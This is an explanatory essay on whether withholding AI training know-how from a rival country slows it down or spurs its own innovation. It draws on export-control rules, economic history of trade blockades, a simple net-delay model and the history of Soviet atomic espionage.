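# Whether controls on AI knowledge spur indigenous innovation in the targeted country

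## What are controls on AI knowledge, and what does the backfire argument claim?

Controls on AI knowledge are laws, official orders and company practices that keep the methods for building artificial intelligence (AI) systems from a chosen country or firm. They are related to the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, but they apply to what engineers know and write down. Supporters expect them to preserve a lead over a rival. Critics answer that a country cut off from foreign methods will develop its own. Some also make the backfire argument, that having to do so will leave the country stronger.

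Know-how means the methods, designs and practical skill needed to build something, not the finished product or the machines that make it. Denial means withholding goods or know-how from a chosen country, whether by law or by company secrecy. The target is the country or firm that has to do without them.

### What counts as AI know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives a working definition of an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for example by making it more capable, cheaper to run or easier to deploy. The definition excludes computing hardware, raw data, finished models and general knowledge that is already public.

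They sort insights by the stage at which developers apply them. Training insights include model architectures (their example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models), training algorithms, ways of cleaning and selecting data at scale, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with computing power and data. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. Examples include storing the model's numbers at lower precision and having it write out intermediate steps before it answers.

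Such methods are valuable because they raise effective compute, which is the quantity of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. A developer with this year's methods can therefore roughly match a competitor that has last year's methods and nearly three times the computing power.

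How easily a method can be kept secret depends first on its size. One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is much harder to take. Secrecy also depends on access, meaning how many people need the method to do their jobs, and on the medium, meaning whether the method is written down in code, slides or a design document, or known only to a few researchers. Another factor is observability, which is how much an outsider can infer from the system's behaviour. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but anyone who used the first "reasoning" models could see that the idea worked.

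Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two properties that affect a secret's value to a rival. Transferability is how easily the method carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is the time until the method becomes outdated or someone else discovers it independently, which can range from weeks to years.

Important methods are generally not easy to guard. The experts at RAND's workshop thought the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They also rated human routes, such as careless talk and recruited insiders, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, from amateurs to the best intelligence services.

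### How methods differ from chips and model weights

Chips are physical objects, so a country that wants a hundred thousand of them has to obtain every one. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a file that is easy to copy. The owner can keep the file on a few guarded servers, but anyone who steals it can run the model immediately.

A thief can use a stolen method to build better models over several generations, given the computing power, data and engineers to use it, but does not get a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that obtained the technique before its publication would have had nothing to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

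A competitor can also acquire a method legitimately, by rediscovery. A capable laboratory may well find the same training trick through its own research, although research will not reproduce another company's exact weights. But part of AI know-how is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by working together and that documents, such as a leaked memo, do not fully capture.

The line between weights and methods is blurred in practice, because downloading a model's weights also reveals its structure. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The training data, data-processing pipeline and training code stay private, as the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

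### The instruments

American export-control law covers technology and information as well as goods, so a company may need a licence to send a controlled design abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Classification would go further by making methods state secrets, open only to people with security clearances. Companies can also choose to stop publishing without being legally required to.

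In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied the rules on foreign nationals to AI models. On 12 June it told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. It had relied partly on its statutory power over "emerging or foundational technologies", and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the use of that power over a model novel. The order covered access to finished models. The same power might also cover methods, though nobody has tried to use it that way.

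An earlier American control came closer to being a control on knowledge, though it was not quite one. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Among other things, the rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out the terms. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and by default the bureau would refuse applications for most of the world, including China. Published weights were exempt, as was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most compute-intensive open-weight model. The rule did not necessarily cover architecture or supporting code. The bureau believed that no model yet met the threshold.

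The weights control ended in practice in May 2025, the date accounts often give, but its formal repeal came later. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 and states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The control provides no evidence of how a targeted country responds, because it covered no known model when it began and officials set it aside two days before companies had to comply.

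### What is in force in December 2026

The November rule puts new American restrictions on chips and on the computing power that foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies. It also removes the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. The chip controls extend to associated software and technology, so some chip know-how needs a licence, but no separate general control covers methods for training and running AI models.

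The closest example comes from China, the usual target in this debate. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or licenses. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives the thresholds for large models: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. If a model meets any one of them, its "core technologies" would need an export licence. ChinaTalk reads these as including architecture design, training optimisation and inference acceleration, which is close to RAND's list of insights. A company could therefore need a licence to send a method abroad even if the model stayed in China, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses to its clients.

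The draft makes broad exceptions. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) relay the commerce ministry's assurance that the controls would not cover methods already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, more or less on filing. The ministry also denies that the controls target any particular country.

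These licences and bans remain proposals. Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still describes a draft on 3 December. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register with the ministry before selling or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad. The ministry says it wants to learn what exporters plan to send and to guard against risks, according to a Q&A reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Older entries in the catalogue also still apply, and some may cover particular AI techniques. But neither the United States nor China now enforces a broad licence requirement on the methods behind advanced models, and no targeted country has faced one long enough for anyone to measure the result.

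### The weak form, the strong form and the reply

The weak form of the backfire argument claims that a targeted country that can no longer buy or borrow something will spend more on making it. This extra research and investment is induced effort. In *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), a brief on American chip controls for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Ansgar Baums writes that restricting access to a technology "first and foremost incentivizes the replacement of it".

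The strong form of the argument claims that the target ends up further ahead than it would have been without the controls. Only this outcome counts as backfire. Baums comes close to asserting it for Chinese chipmaking, where he calls the effect of the controls "ironically beneficial". Before the controls, Chinese electronics companies preferred foreign chips because they were better and cheaper. Afterwards, the companies had to invest in domestic suppliers, and China's leadership, which had tolerated waste and corruption in the chip programme, lost patience with both.

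Dates make the difference between the two forms clear. Let t₀ be the date the target would reach some capability without the denial, and t₁ the date it does so with the denial. Net delay is t₁ − t₀, including the effects of induced effort and leaks. Backfire requires net delay to be negative, meaning that the target reaches the capability sooner because of the denial. Net delay can be positive even when induced effort is very large, for example if the target works twice as hard and still arrives two years late.

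Many writers use "backfire" more loosely. Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, warn that restrictions "may backfire" by spurring the breakthroughs they aim to stop. Under the stricter definition, such a breakthrough counts as backfire only if it leaves the targeted country better placed than continued access would have.

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, makes the opposing claim that well-designed controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and field advanced AI. It disputes that the controls caused China's push to make its own chips, since Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the main American controls. Baums accepts this history and dates the first Chinese strategy papers on chip dependence to 2009. He adds that the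 fund raised about $20 billion, then another $32 billion in 2019, with poor early results. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the programme would have kept producing poor results if foreign chips had stayed on sale.

The two sides also measure different things. Baums focuses mostly on China's chip industry, while the foundation focuses on Chinese AI models. Both could be right, because a denial could hold Chinese AI back for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the end.

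Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, makes the fullest case for denying access to methods in particular. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that American laboratories could gain an edge worth 10 to 100 times more computing power if they kept their secrets. He estimated that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a tenfold edge would equal a two-year lead and a hundredfold edge a four-year lead. He thought it perverse to make computing perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese laboratories while methods of similar value leaked at parties. His estimate of the edge depends on the assumption that Chinese researchers would not find equivalent methods themselves, which the critics doubt.

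### Why evidence about goods only partly carries over

Baums's argument is based on chips, and so is most of the foundation's, although the foundation lists "model know-how" among the things worth withholding. Most of the available evidence on denial also concerns goods. Goods differ from knowledge in several ways, some of which make denial more likely to backfire and some less.

One difference is that leaks do less damage to chip controls than to secrecy about methods. The foundation observes that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, while training a large model takes a large, steady supply, so a chip embargo can still hurt the target even if some chips get through. A method that one engineer can remember has to leak only once for the target to have it. Secrecy about methods may therefore slow a target less than the evidence on chip controls suggests.

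Controls on AI knowledge may also stimulate domestic innovation less than chip controls do. The core of Baums's case is that a chip embargo gives domestic chipmakers customers who previously bought abroad. AI companies seldom sell their best training methods to competitors, so withholding them diverts few customers, and Chinese laboratories already had good reason to look for better methods. The requirements for replacement differ too. The most advanced chipmaking machines depend on hundreds of specialised suppliers, according to Baums, while a laboratory replacing a training method needs able researchers and enough computing power to run experiments.

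The historical cases also don't separate goods from know-how cleanly. The Chinese commerce ministry says that solar technology usually goes abroad with the sale, installation and tuning of production lines. An embargo on such equipment also cuts off the teaching that comes with it, so a study of the embargo will measure the combined effect of losing both. Know-how that moves without equipment is even harder to study, because nobody records when a laboratory learns a technique the way customs officers record shipments of machines.

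## How could withholding know-how speed a rival up, and how does it slow one down?

When a country loses access to something, producing it at home becomes more rewarding, but the loss can also deprive its engineers of teachers, equipment and customers. A denial backfires only if the added reward outweighs those losses. A country can benefit from being denied goods in some ways that apply weakly, or not at all, when it is denied methods.

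### A protected home market

When foreign products disappear or become more expensive, their buyers turn to domestic suppliers. Those sales can keep young firms in business while they gain experience and bring down their costs. Economists call the case for deliberately creating such a market the infant-industry argument. The argument is hard to test, because governments choose which industries to protect and nobody can observe how a protected industry would have done without help.

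The Napoleonic Wars created something close to an experiment by shielding some parts of the French Empire from British competition more than others. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) compares these areas. From 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. British merchants kept smuggling cotton yarn into the empire, but had to go through places such as Malta and Gibraltar. The detour raised the cost of reaching northern France, just across the Channel, far more than the cost of reaching the south. For the average department (a French administrative district), the effective distance to London rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres over land to 1,055.

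Juhász counted mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. Spinning grew most where trade with Britain had become most difficult. A department at the 75th percentile of the rise in trade costs was predicted to add more capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference was about equal to the average department's capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no comparable new technology to adopt, showed no such pattern.

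The effect outlasted the wars. For every extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Departments with more spindles because of the blockade also had more productive spinning firms 30 years later. Their industrial output per person was higher in 1860, but not after that.

This is good evidence that temporary protection can establish an industry in a place for generations. It is weaker evidence that France as a whole gained, because the method compares French regions with one another. While the north expanded, modern spinning firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Tariffs still shielded French spinners after the wars, although Juhász notes that French cotton exports rose substantially, which suggests that some firms had become competitive abroad. The blockade also mostly spread existing technology. Better-protected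 departments bought more machines, but not a larger share of the newer type.

In the American Economic Association's summary of the study, Juhász is cautious about applying the result today, saying that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier" and that companies now move technology and people around the world much more easily. A country already close to the leader has less to gain from being sheltered while it catches up.

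The blockade helped French spinners by keeping out a competing product. Withholding a training method does little to shield local developers from competition, since AI companies seldom sell their methods anyway. A ban on selling finished AI models would leave those developers with customers who might otherwise have chosen the foreign model.

### A higher return on substitutes

Withholding know-how can also change what inventors work on. In the theory of directed technical change, inventors favour the most profitable technologies, and the supply of inputs affects which ones those are. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two opposing forces. The price effect draws inventors towards technologies that use scarce inputs, because goods made with those inputs become more expensive, while the market-size effect draws them towards technologies that use abundant inputs, because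 more producers will buy machines that use those inputs.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows how the forces interact. Suppose manufacturers can use either of two inputs, and each needs its own machines. The value V of a new machine design for input i is proportional to

p^(1/α) × Z

where p is the price of the finished good made with that input, Z is the quantity of the input available and α is a fixed feature of the production process. A larger supply raises Z, but it also lowers p. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily users switch between the inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger and inventors concentrate on the input that has become more abundant. If σ is below 1, they concentrate on getting more out of the scarce one. By this logic, a country that loses foreign chips will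 work on improving domestic chips if these are a reasonable substitute. If they are not, it will look for ways to do more with the foreign chips it still has.

The American Civil War provided a test. In 1860 Britain bought 77% of its raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. After the war began in April 1861, the Union navy's blockade cut off much of the American supply, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier, had shorter fibres and held its seeds more tightly. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 and identified three kinds of machine that dealt with these problems: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and carding machines with devices for removing dirt. The paper compared them with 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning cotton.

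Before the war, the three technologies accounted for about 4–6% of the patents in this field. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and fell back to 6% by 1867. Hanlon's main estimate implies that patenting in the three technologies roughly tripled relative to the other 19. Hanlon ran the same calculation on all 1,540 possible sets of three technologies, and almost no other set showed as large a rise.

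The inventions helped mills waste less Indian cotton. Hanlon calculates that mills initially wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used, and 15.5–17.9% by 1866–1868, a 19–30% cut in the waste rate. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton also recovered from late 1862 onward, even though Indian cotton had become much more plentiful relative to American cotton. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had become more plentiful too, but inventors paid little attention to these smaller supplies, and their relative prices stayed low. This supports the theory's further prediction that, if σ is above 2, invention can raise demand for the abundant input enough to increase its relative price.

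Britain was still worse off. Textile output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Even after the improvements, about 10% of Indian cotton was wasted, much more than with other cotton. The episode is strong evidence that a cutoff can induce inventive effort, but there is no sign that the cutoff backfired. Britain also already had a large and inventive machine industry, and it had lost a raw material, so its engineers did not have to discover something that foreigners were keeping secret.

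A more recent case comes closer to the strong form of the backfire argument. In 2010 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that industries more exposed to the restrictions increased their rare-earth-related innovation and their exports relative to less exposed industries. In their economic model, technological adjustment offset the welfare losses from the restrictions. They write in a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, that industries inside China did not benefit from their access to cheap rare earths. But the stronger export performance relative to less exposed industries does not prove that the buyers did better than they would have with unrestricted supplies. This case, too, involved the loss of a material rather than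 know-how.

The same mechanism can apply to know-how. Secret methods have no market price, but a laboratory can value a method by the computing it would save. A technique that halves the cost of a training run is worth up to half the run's budget. It is worth more when computing is scarce, so a chip embargo encourages research into efficient methods even if nobody withholds any. Withholding methods adds to that incentive because a laboratory can no longer wait for a rival's next paper, which is often cheaper than doing the research itself.

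### State support, independence and neglected paths

Denying a country goods or know-how can lead its government to redirect spending, but this helps only if the money goes to something useful. Napoleon disliked the French cotton industry's dependence on imported fibre, so in 1810 he offered one million francs for a flax-spinning machine and put high tariffs on raw cotton. Yet cotton, which he wanted flax to replace, was the only textile that flourished in the empire during the wars, according to Juhász.

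Independence from foreign suppliers is a different kind of benefit, because a country that gains it may be no more advanced than before, but foreign governments have less power over it. Branstetter (2024), in the Brookings Institution working paper *Export controls and U.S.-China technology competition in an interdependent world*, reports that people inside China's semiconductor industry have become much more optimistic about surviving without key American inputs. Independence matters most for goods, because a supplier can stop deliveries at any time but cannot take back a method someone has already learned. A country that relies on foreign know-how mainly risks losing access to new methods.

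A target may also find something that the leader overlooked. Followers with access to the leader's methods have good reason to copy them, since copying costs less and is safer than exploring. Before the American Civil War began in 1861, American cotton was easy to get, and British inventors showed little interest in machines for Indian cotton. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer of textile machines, made no cotton gins before the war. Hanlon found in the firm's order books that it then went through four gin designs in about four years. AI researchers who cannot copy a foreign technique might try an approach that nobody else has pursued seriously.

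Exploring approaches the leader has neglected could give the target country a method it would never have gotten by waiting. But the leader may have ignored an approach because it is worse, and a laboratory can spend years finding that out.

### Lost teachers and duplicated work

French cotton spinning also shows how a lack of know-how can hold an industry back. Until 1843 Britain prohibited the export of spinning machines and the emigration of engineers and skilled workers. Juhász explains that the French obtained blueprints anyway but had limited access to the tacit knowledge British workers had acquired on the job. By one estimate France had 900 spinning jennies in 1790, against 18,000 in Britain. At the start of the blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

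The French tried to solve the problem by hiring teachers. The royal government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers in machine building. In Toulouse, an entrepreneur recruited 12 engineers from Britain to build a water-powered mill for more than 500 workers. When the mill was finished, three of the engineers went to a firm in Aix and another to a firm in the Gironde, taking their experience with them. An employer in Amiens brought over a group of English workers each year from 1788 to 1790 to build machines and train French staff.

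Nobody has isolated the effect of the British ban as Juhász did for the blockade. British competition also discouraged French firms from mechanising, so the ban cannot explain the whole gap. But France's dependence on British instructors suggests that withholding skill slowed the French even when they had the drawings. A ban on documents alone would harm a target less than one that also stops engineers from moving between countries.

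Research partners matter as well as teachers. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation (2026)* uses patents and the research they cite to estimate how much American inventors depend on foreign science. It projects that a complete end to cross-border knowledge flows would reduce the productivity of American innovation by 48% across 11 critical technology areas combined, and by more than 50% in AI. This is an extreme case, and it concerns the United States, which is usually the country withholding knowledge. The estimates also cover only lines of research that appear in past citations, so they leave out anything new that isolated researchers might have found. Still, they suggest that even a leading country would have trouble replacing foreign ideas with its own.

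When know-how is withheld, the targeted country's researchers have to repeat work that others have already done. This duplication is particularly wasteful because a training technique that one company has developed could serve every other company at almost no extra cost, whereas a chip that goes to one company is unavailable to the others. But researchers who find a method themselves also learn why the alternatives fail, which may help them with the next problem.

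### Missing inputs and smaller markets

AI methods are of little use without computing power, so denying a targeted country chips can make the methods it already has less useful and limit its ability to run the experiments that would uncover new ones. A country with plenty of chips also gets less from them if it lacks efficient methods.

Scarce inputs can also reduce the benefit of a protected market. During the Napoleonic blockade, the price of raw cotton rose sharply throughout France. For Brazilian cotton, the variety Juhász could compare, it rose more than in London. French spinners gained protection from British yarn but paid more for raw cotton. The protection outweighed the extra cost in the north, where smuggling was difficult, but apparently not in much of the south.

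Restrictions can also leave a company with fewer customers over whom to spread its research costs. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows (2025)* finds that Chinese technology companies focused on the American market filed fewer patents overseas as that market shrank, and attributes this to a weaker incentive to innovate. Overseas patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since a company that expects to sell less abroad has less reason to pay for patents there, even if it invents just as much.

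The harm from losing foreign sales depends largely on the size of the market that remains. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, lost sales overseas but had preferential access to China's rapid construction of 5G networks, which Branstetter says made up for the loss. A company from a small country could not count on a home market that large. Withholding know-how reduces a company's foreign sales only when it comes with trade restrictions, or when the company's products fall so far behind that foreigners stop buying them.

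### Why a demonstration narrows the search

When a company sells a new kind of AI system, as happened with the first reasoning models, its competitors learn that the idea works, even if the method stays secret. That knowledge alone can shorten their search for the method.

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for achieving a new capability. Each idea takes a month to test, at most one of them works, and the laboratory thinks there is only a 20% chance that any of them does. Testing them until one works or all have failed would take 9.1 months on average and succeed one time in five, which comes to 45.5 months of work per success. If a competitor then demonstrates the capability, and the laboratory is confident that one of its ten ideas must be responsible, the expected search falls to 5.5 months. The competitor has removed the risk that all ten ideas are wrong without revealing which one is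 right.

A demonstration also makes it easier for a rival to keep going. Managers can justify a large budget for something a competitor has already achieved, and researchers have less reason to give up after the first few failures. The product's benchmark results, answers and response times may also offer clues to its design, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy actors. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge tend to reduce the cost of reproducing it. Controls that raise this cost delay reproduction for a limited time, and they mainly deter actors for whom the capability was barely worth having. A large state that badly wants the capability is unlikely to be among them, and higher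 costs are more likely to delay its success than to stop it from trying.

### A simple model of net delay

A small model can show how rediscovery, extra effort and leaks combine. It does not come from a published study, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Consider one method that a leader has just put to use in a product. All times run from that moment, in months:

- d is the time until the method would reach the target through ordinary diffusion, such as publications and people changing jobs, if nobody withheld it.
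- r is the time the target would need to rediscover it with its normal research effort.
- s is the proportional increase in effort that the denial induces, so s = 0.5 means 50% more.
- l is the time until the method leaks despite the denial.

With the denial in place, the target gets the method through a leak or through its own research, whichever comes sooner. Net delay, D, is that time minus the time that ordinary diffusion would have taken:

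D = min(l, r/(1 + s)) − d

Suppose that d is 6 months and r is 24 months. If the denial induces no extra effort and nothing leaks, the target gets the method 18 months late. If the target raises its effort by half, rediscovery takes 24/1.5 = 16 months, and the delay falls to 10 months. An increase of this size is plausible. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that research spending rose 49.1% among Chinese firms that lost access to certain American goods. In this example, the extra effort recovers eight of the 18 months, so the denial still slows the target down.

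Denial backfires on this method only if r/(1 + s) is smaller than d, which requires s to exceed r/d − 1. Here that threshold is 24/6 − 1 = 3, so the target would have to devote more than four times its normal effort to the search. The threshold is lower for methods that are easy to rediscover or slow to spread. If r were 9 months instead of 24, an increase in effort of just over 50% would be enough.

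A leak can matter more than the extra research. If the method leaks after 9 months, the net delay is only 3 months, and the target's extra research has not changed the date. An observer who saw the large research budget and the early success might credit the budget instead of the leak. A leak that would have happened anyway cannot make withholding backfire, because d already includes it. A leak could cause backfire only if the denial prompted the target to spy so much more that it got the method sooner than it would have through open diffusion.

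### How the target could catch up later

The target might keep its larger research effort after it has obtained the method. Suppose this makes its progress faster by a fraction b than it would have been without the denial. It then recovers b months of lost time each month, so it makes up a net delay of D months in D/b months. A 10-month delay takes 100 months, or more than eight years, to make up if b is 0.1, but only 20 months if b is 0.5. After that, the target is further ahead than it would have been, so a denial can delay one method and still backfire in the long run.

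If research effort rises by 50%, b may not be 0.5. If a fifth of a laboratory's progress comes from its own research and the rest from work elsewhere, increasing its own research by half speeds up its total progress by only about a tenth. If the denial also reduces what the laboratory learns from others, b could be zero or negative.

The extra effort also has to last. British patents for handling Indian cotton fell back to about their pre-war share within two years of the end of the Civil War. The French departments that gained spinning capacity behind Napoleon's blockade were still attracting more of it 75 years later. The difference may be that these departments had built factories and an experienced workforce, while British inventors were responding to a temporary shortage. Withholding AI know-how would be more likely to produce lasting gains if it led the targeted country to train researchers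 and build laboratories than if it set off a hurried search for a single method.

### Diminishing returns and a moving frontier

The formula assumes that 50% more effort makes rediscovery 50% faster. The speedup is usually smaller, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and additional researchers may repeat one another's mistakes. If speed instead rises with the square root of effort, rediscovery in the example takes 24/√1.5, or about 19.6 months, and the net delay is about 13.6 months instead of 10. For the control to backfire on the method, the rival would have to put in more than 16 times the normal effort.

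Skilled people may also be in short supply. Branstetter considers a shortage of trained engineers the largest barrier to further progress at America's leading semiconductor and information technology companies. A targeted country with a similar shortage cannot turn 50% more money into 50% more research, because some of the money will go to higher salaries for the people it already has.

The target may also move researchers from other projects, which speeds up work on one method but slows work on another. The same problem arises when the leader withholds several methods at once. If the enlarged team in the example splits its time between two equally difficult methods, each gets three-quarters of the normal effort and takes 32 months to find. The net delay for each rises to 26 months. Withholding several methods can therefore slow a target more than the formula would suggest if applied to each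 method separately, unless work on one method happens to reveal the other.

The formula also assumes that r is fixed and that the method is equally useful whenever it arrives. Rediscovery may get easier as public research advances, which would shorten the delay. Meanwhile, the leader keeps advancing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading AI models has grown about fivefold a year, and that effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, has grown more than tenfold a year. A method that the target finds 16 months after the leader may by then be close to obsolete. The target will have missed most of the period when the method was valuable, or it may skip the method and adopt its successor, in which case the date of rediscovery is a poor measure of how far behind it is.

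## What happened when atomic secrets were withheld from the Soviet Union, Britain and China?

The best-documented attempts to withhold know-how concern the atomic bomb. The United States kept its methods from the Soviet Union during the Second World War and from Britain after 1946, and the Soviet Union stopped sharing its own with China in 1959. All three countries still built a bomb, testing their first in 1949, 1952 and 1964 respectively. Those dates alone do not show that denial failed, since each country might have built one sooner with help. But historians have pieced together much of what each country already knew, what leaked, and which part of the work took longest.

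### What the Soviet Union knew before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists were near the frontier before the secrecy began. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian David Holloway says Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in 1941 that an explosive chain reaction would need about 10 kilograms of material. They built on an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the 1940 memorandum that started British bomb research.

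Germany's invasion in June 1941 stopped most of this work. Georgii Flerov, another Soviet physicist, then noticed that American journals no longer published new papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded from their absence that the Americans had a secret project. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge that the Soviet Union start its own. It is unclear whether the letter changed anything.

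In autumn 1941 a spy got Britain's MAUD report to Moscow. The report, written that July by a committee of British physicists, found that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge. Holloway estimates that the project employed perhaps a thousand people by early 1945.

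The most valuable leaks came from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team there, and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old American, both supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Kurchatov's team had no plutonium to study, but learned from Fuchs that its atoms split spontaneously at a high rate, which rules out the simpler method of firing one piece of plutonium into another. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

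Yet Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after the United States used one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed the decree that began a crash programme. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, including miners and builders. He was responding to the weapon itself and to the political pressure he expected the Americans to exert with it. He already had a description of the design, so the American refusal to share it can hardly explain the surge in effort. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Washington had told him about the project beforehand.

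Days after Hiroshima, the American government gave away part of the remaining secret by publishing the Smyth Report, an official technical history of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected reporters and former employees to talk anyway, and wanted an authorised account to mark what they were free to discuss. The report left out the most advanced technical details. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes at length the historian Michael Gordin, who argues that Groves's critics had the better case because even a general outline saved the Soviets time. Soviet engineers used the report as a guide to methods of separating uranium isotopes and as a checklist of problems to solve. The thousands of people whom the state had drafted into the work used it as a textbook.

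### Uranium and plutonium set the pace

Fuchs sent the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists tested what was essentially a copy on 29 August 1949, more than four years later. They needed most of that time to obtain the plutonium.

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Groves was trying to keep the world's supply in Western hands, and that December he claimed control of about 90% of known uranium and thorium. American troops had also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet occupation. A Soviet search party found another 100 tons in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, about as much time as some historians think all the spying saved.

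Large uranium deposits were found in 1946 in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 some 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. The Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after its American counterpart. The first reactor for producing plutonium started in June 1948, although Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947. The effort to enrich uranium went even worse and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

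Leaked know-how weakened the Western embargo on materials. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Western control of high-grade uranium ore made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviets to build, but their poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium. Plutonium works only in a more difficult bomb design, which spies had given the Soviets.

### How much time did the spies save?

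*Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995) gives the best-known estimate, Holloway's, that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so on this estimate the intelligence saved between 16 months and a little over three years. Other accounts commonly say one to two years. Holloway bases his estimate on the strength of Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering, and on how far Soviet research had got by 1941. It is an informed guess about people and institutions, and he did not derive it from a reconstruction of the programme's schedule.

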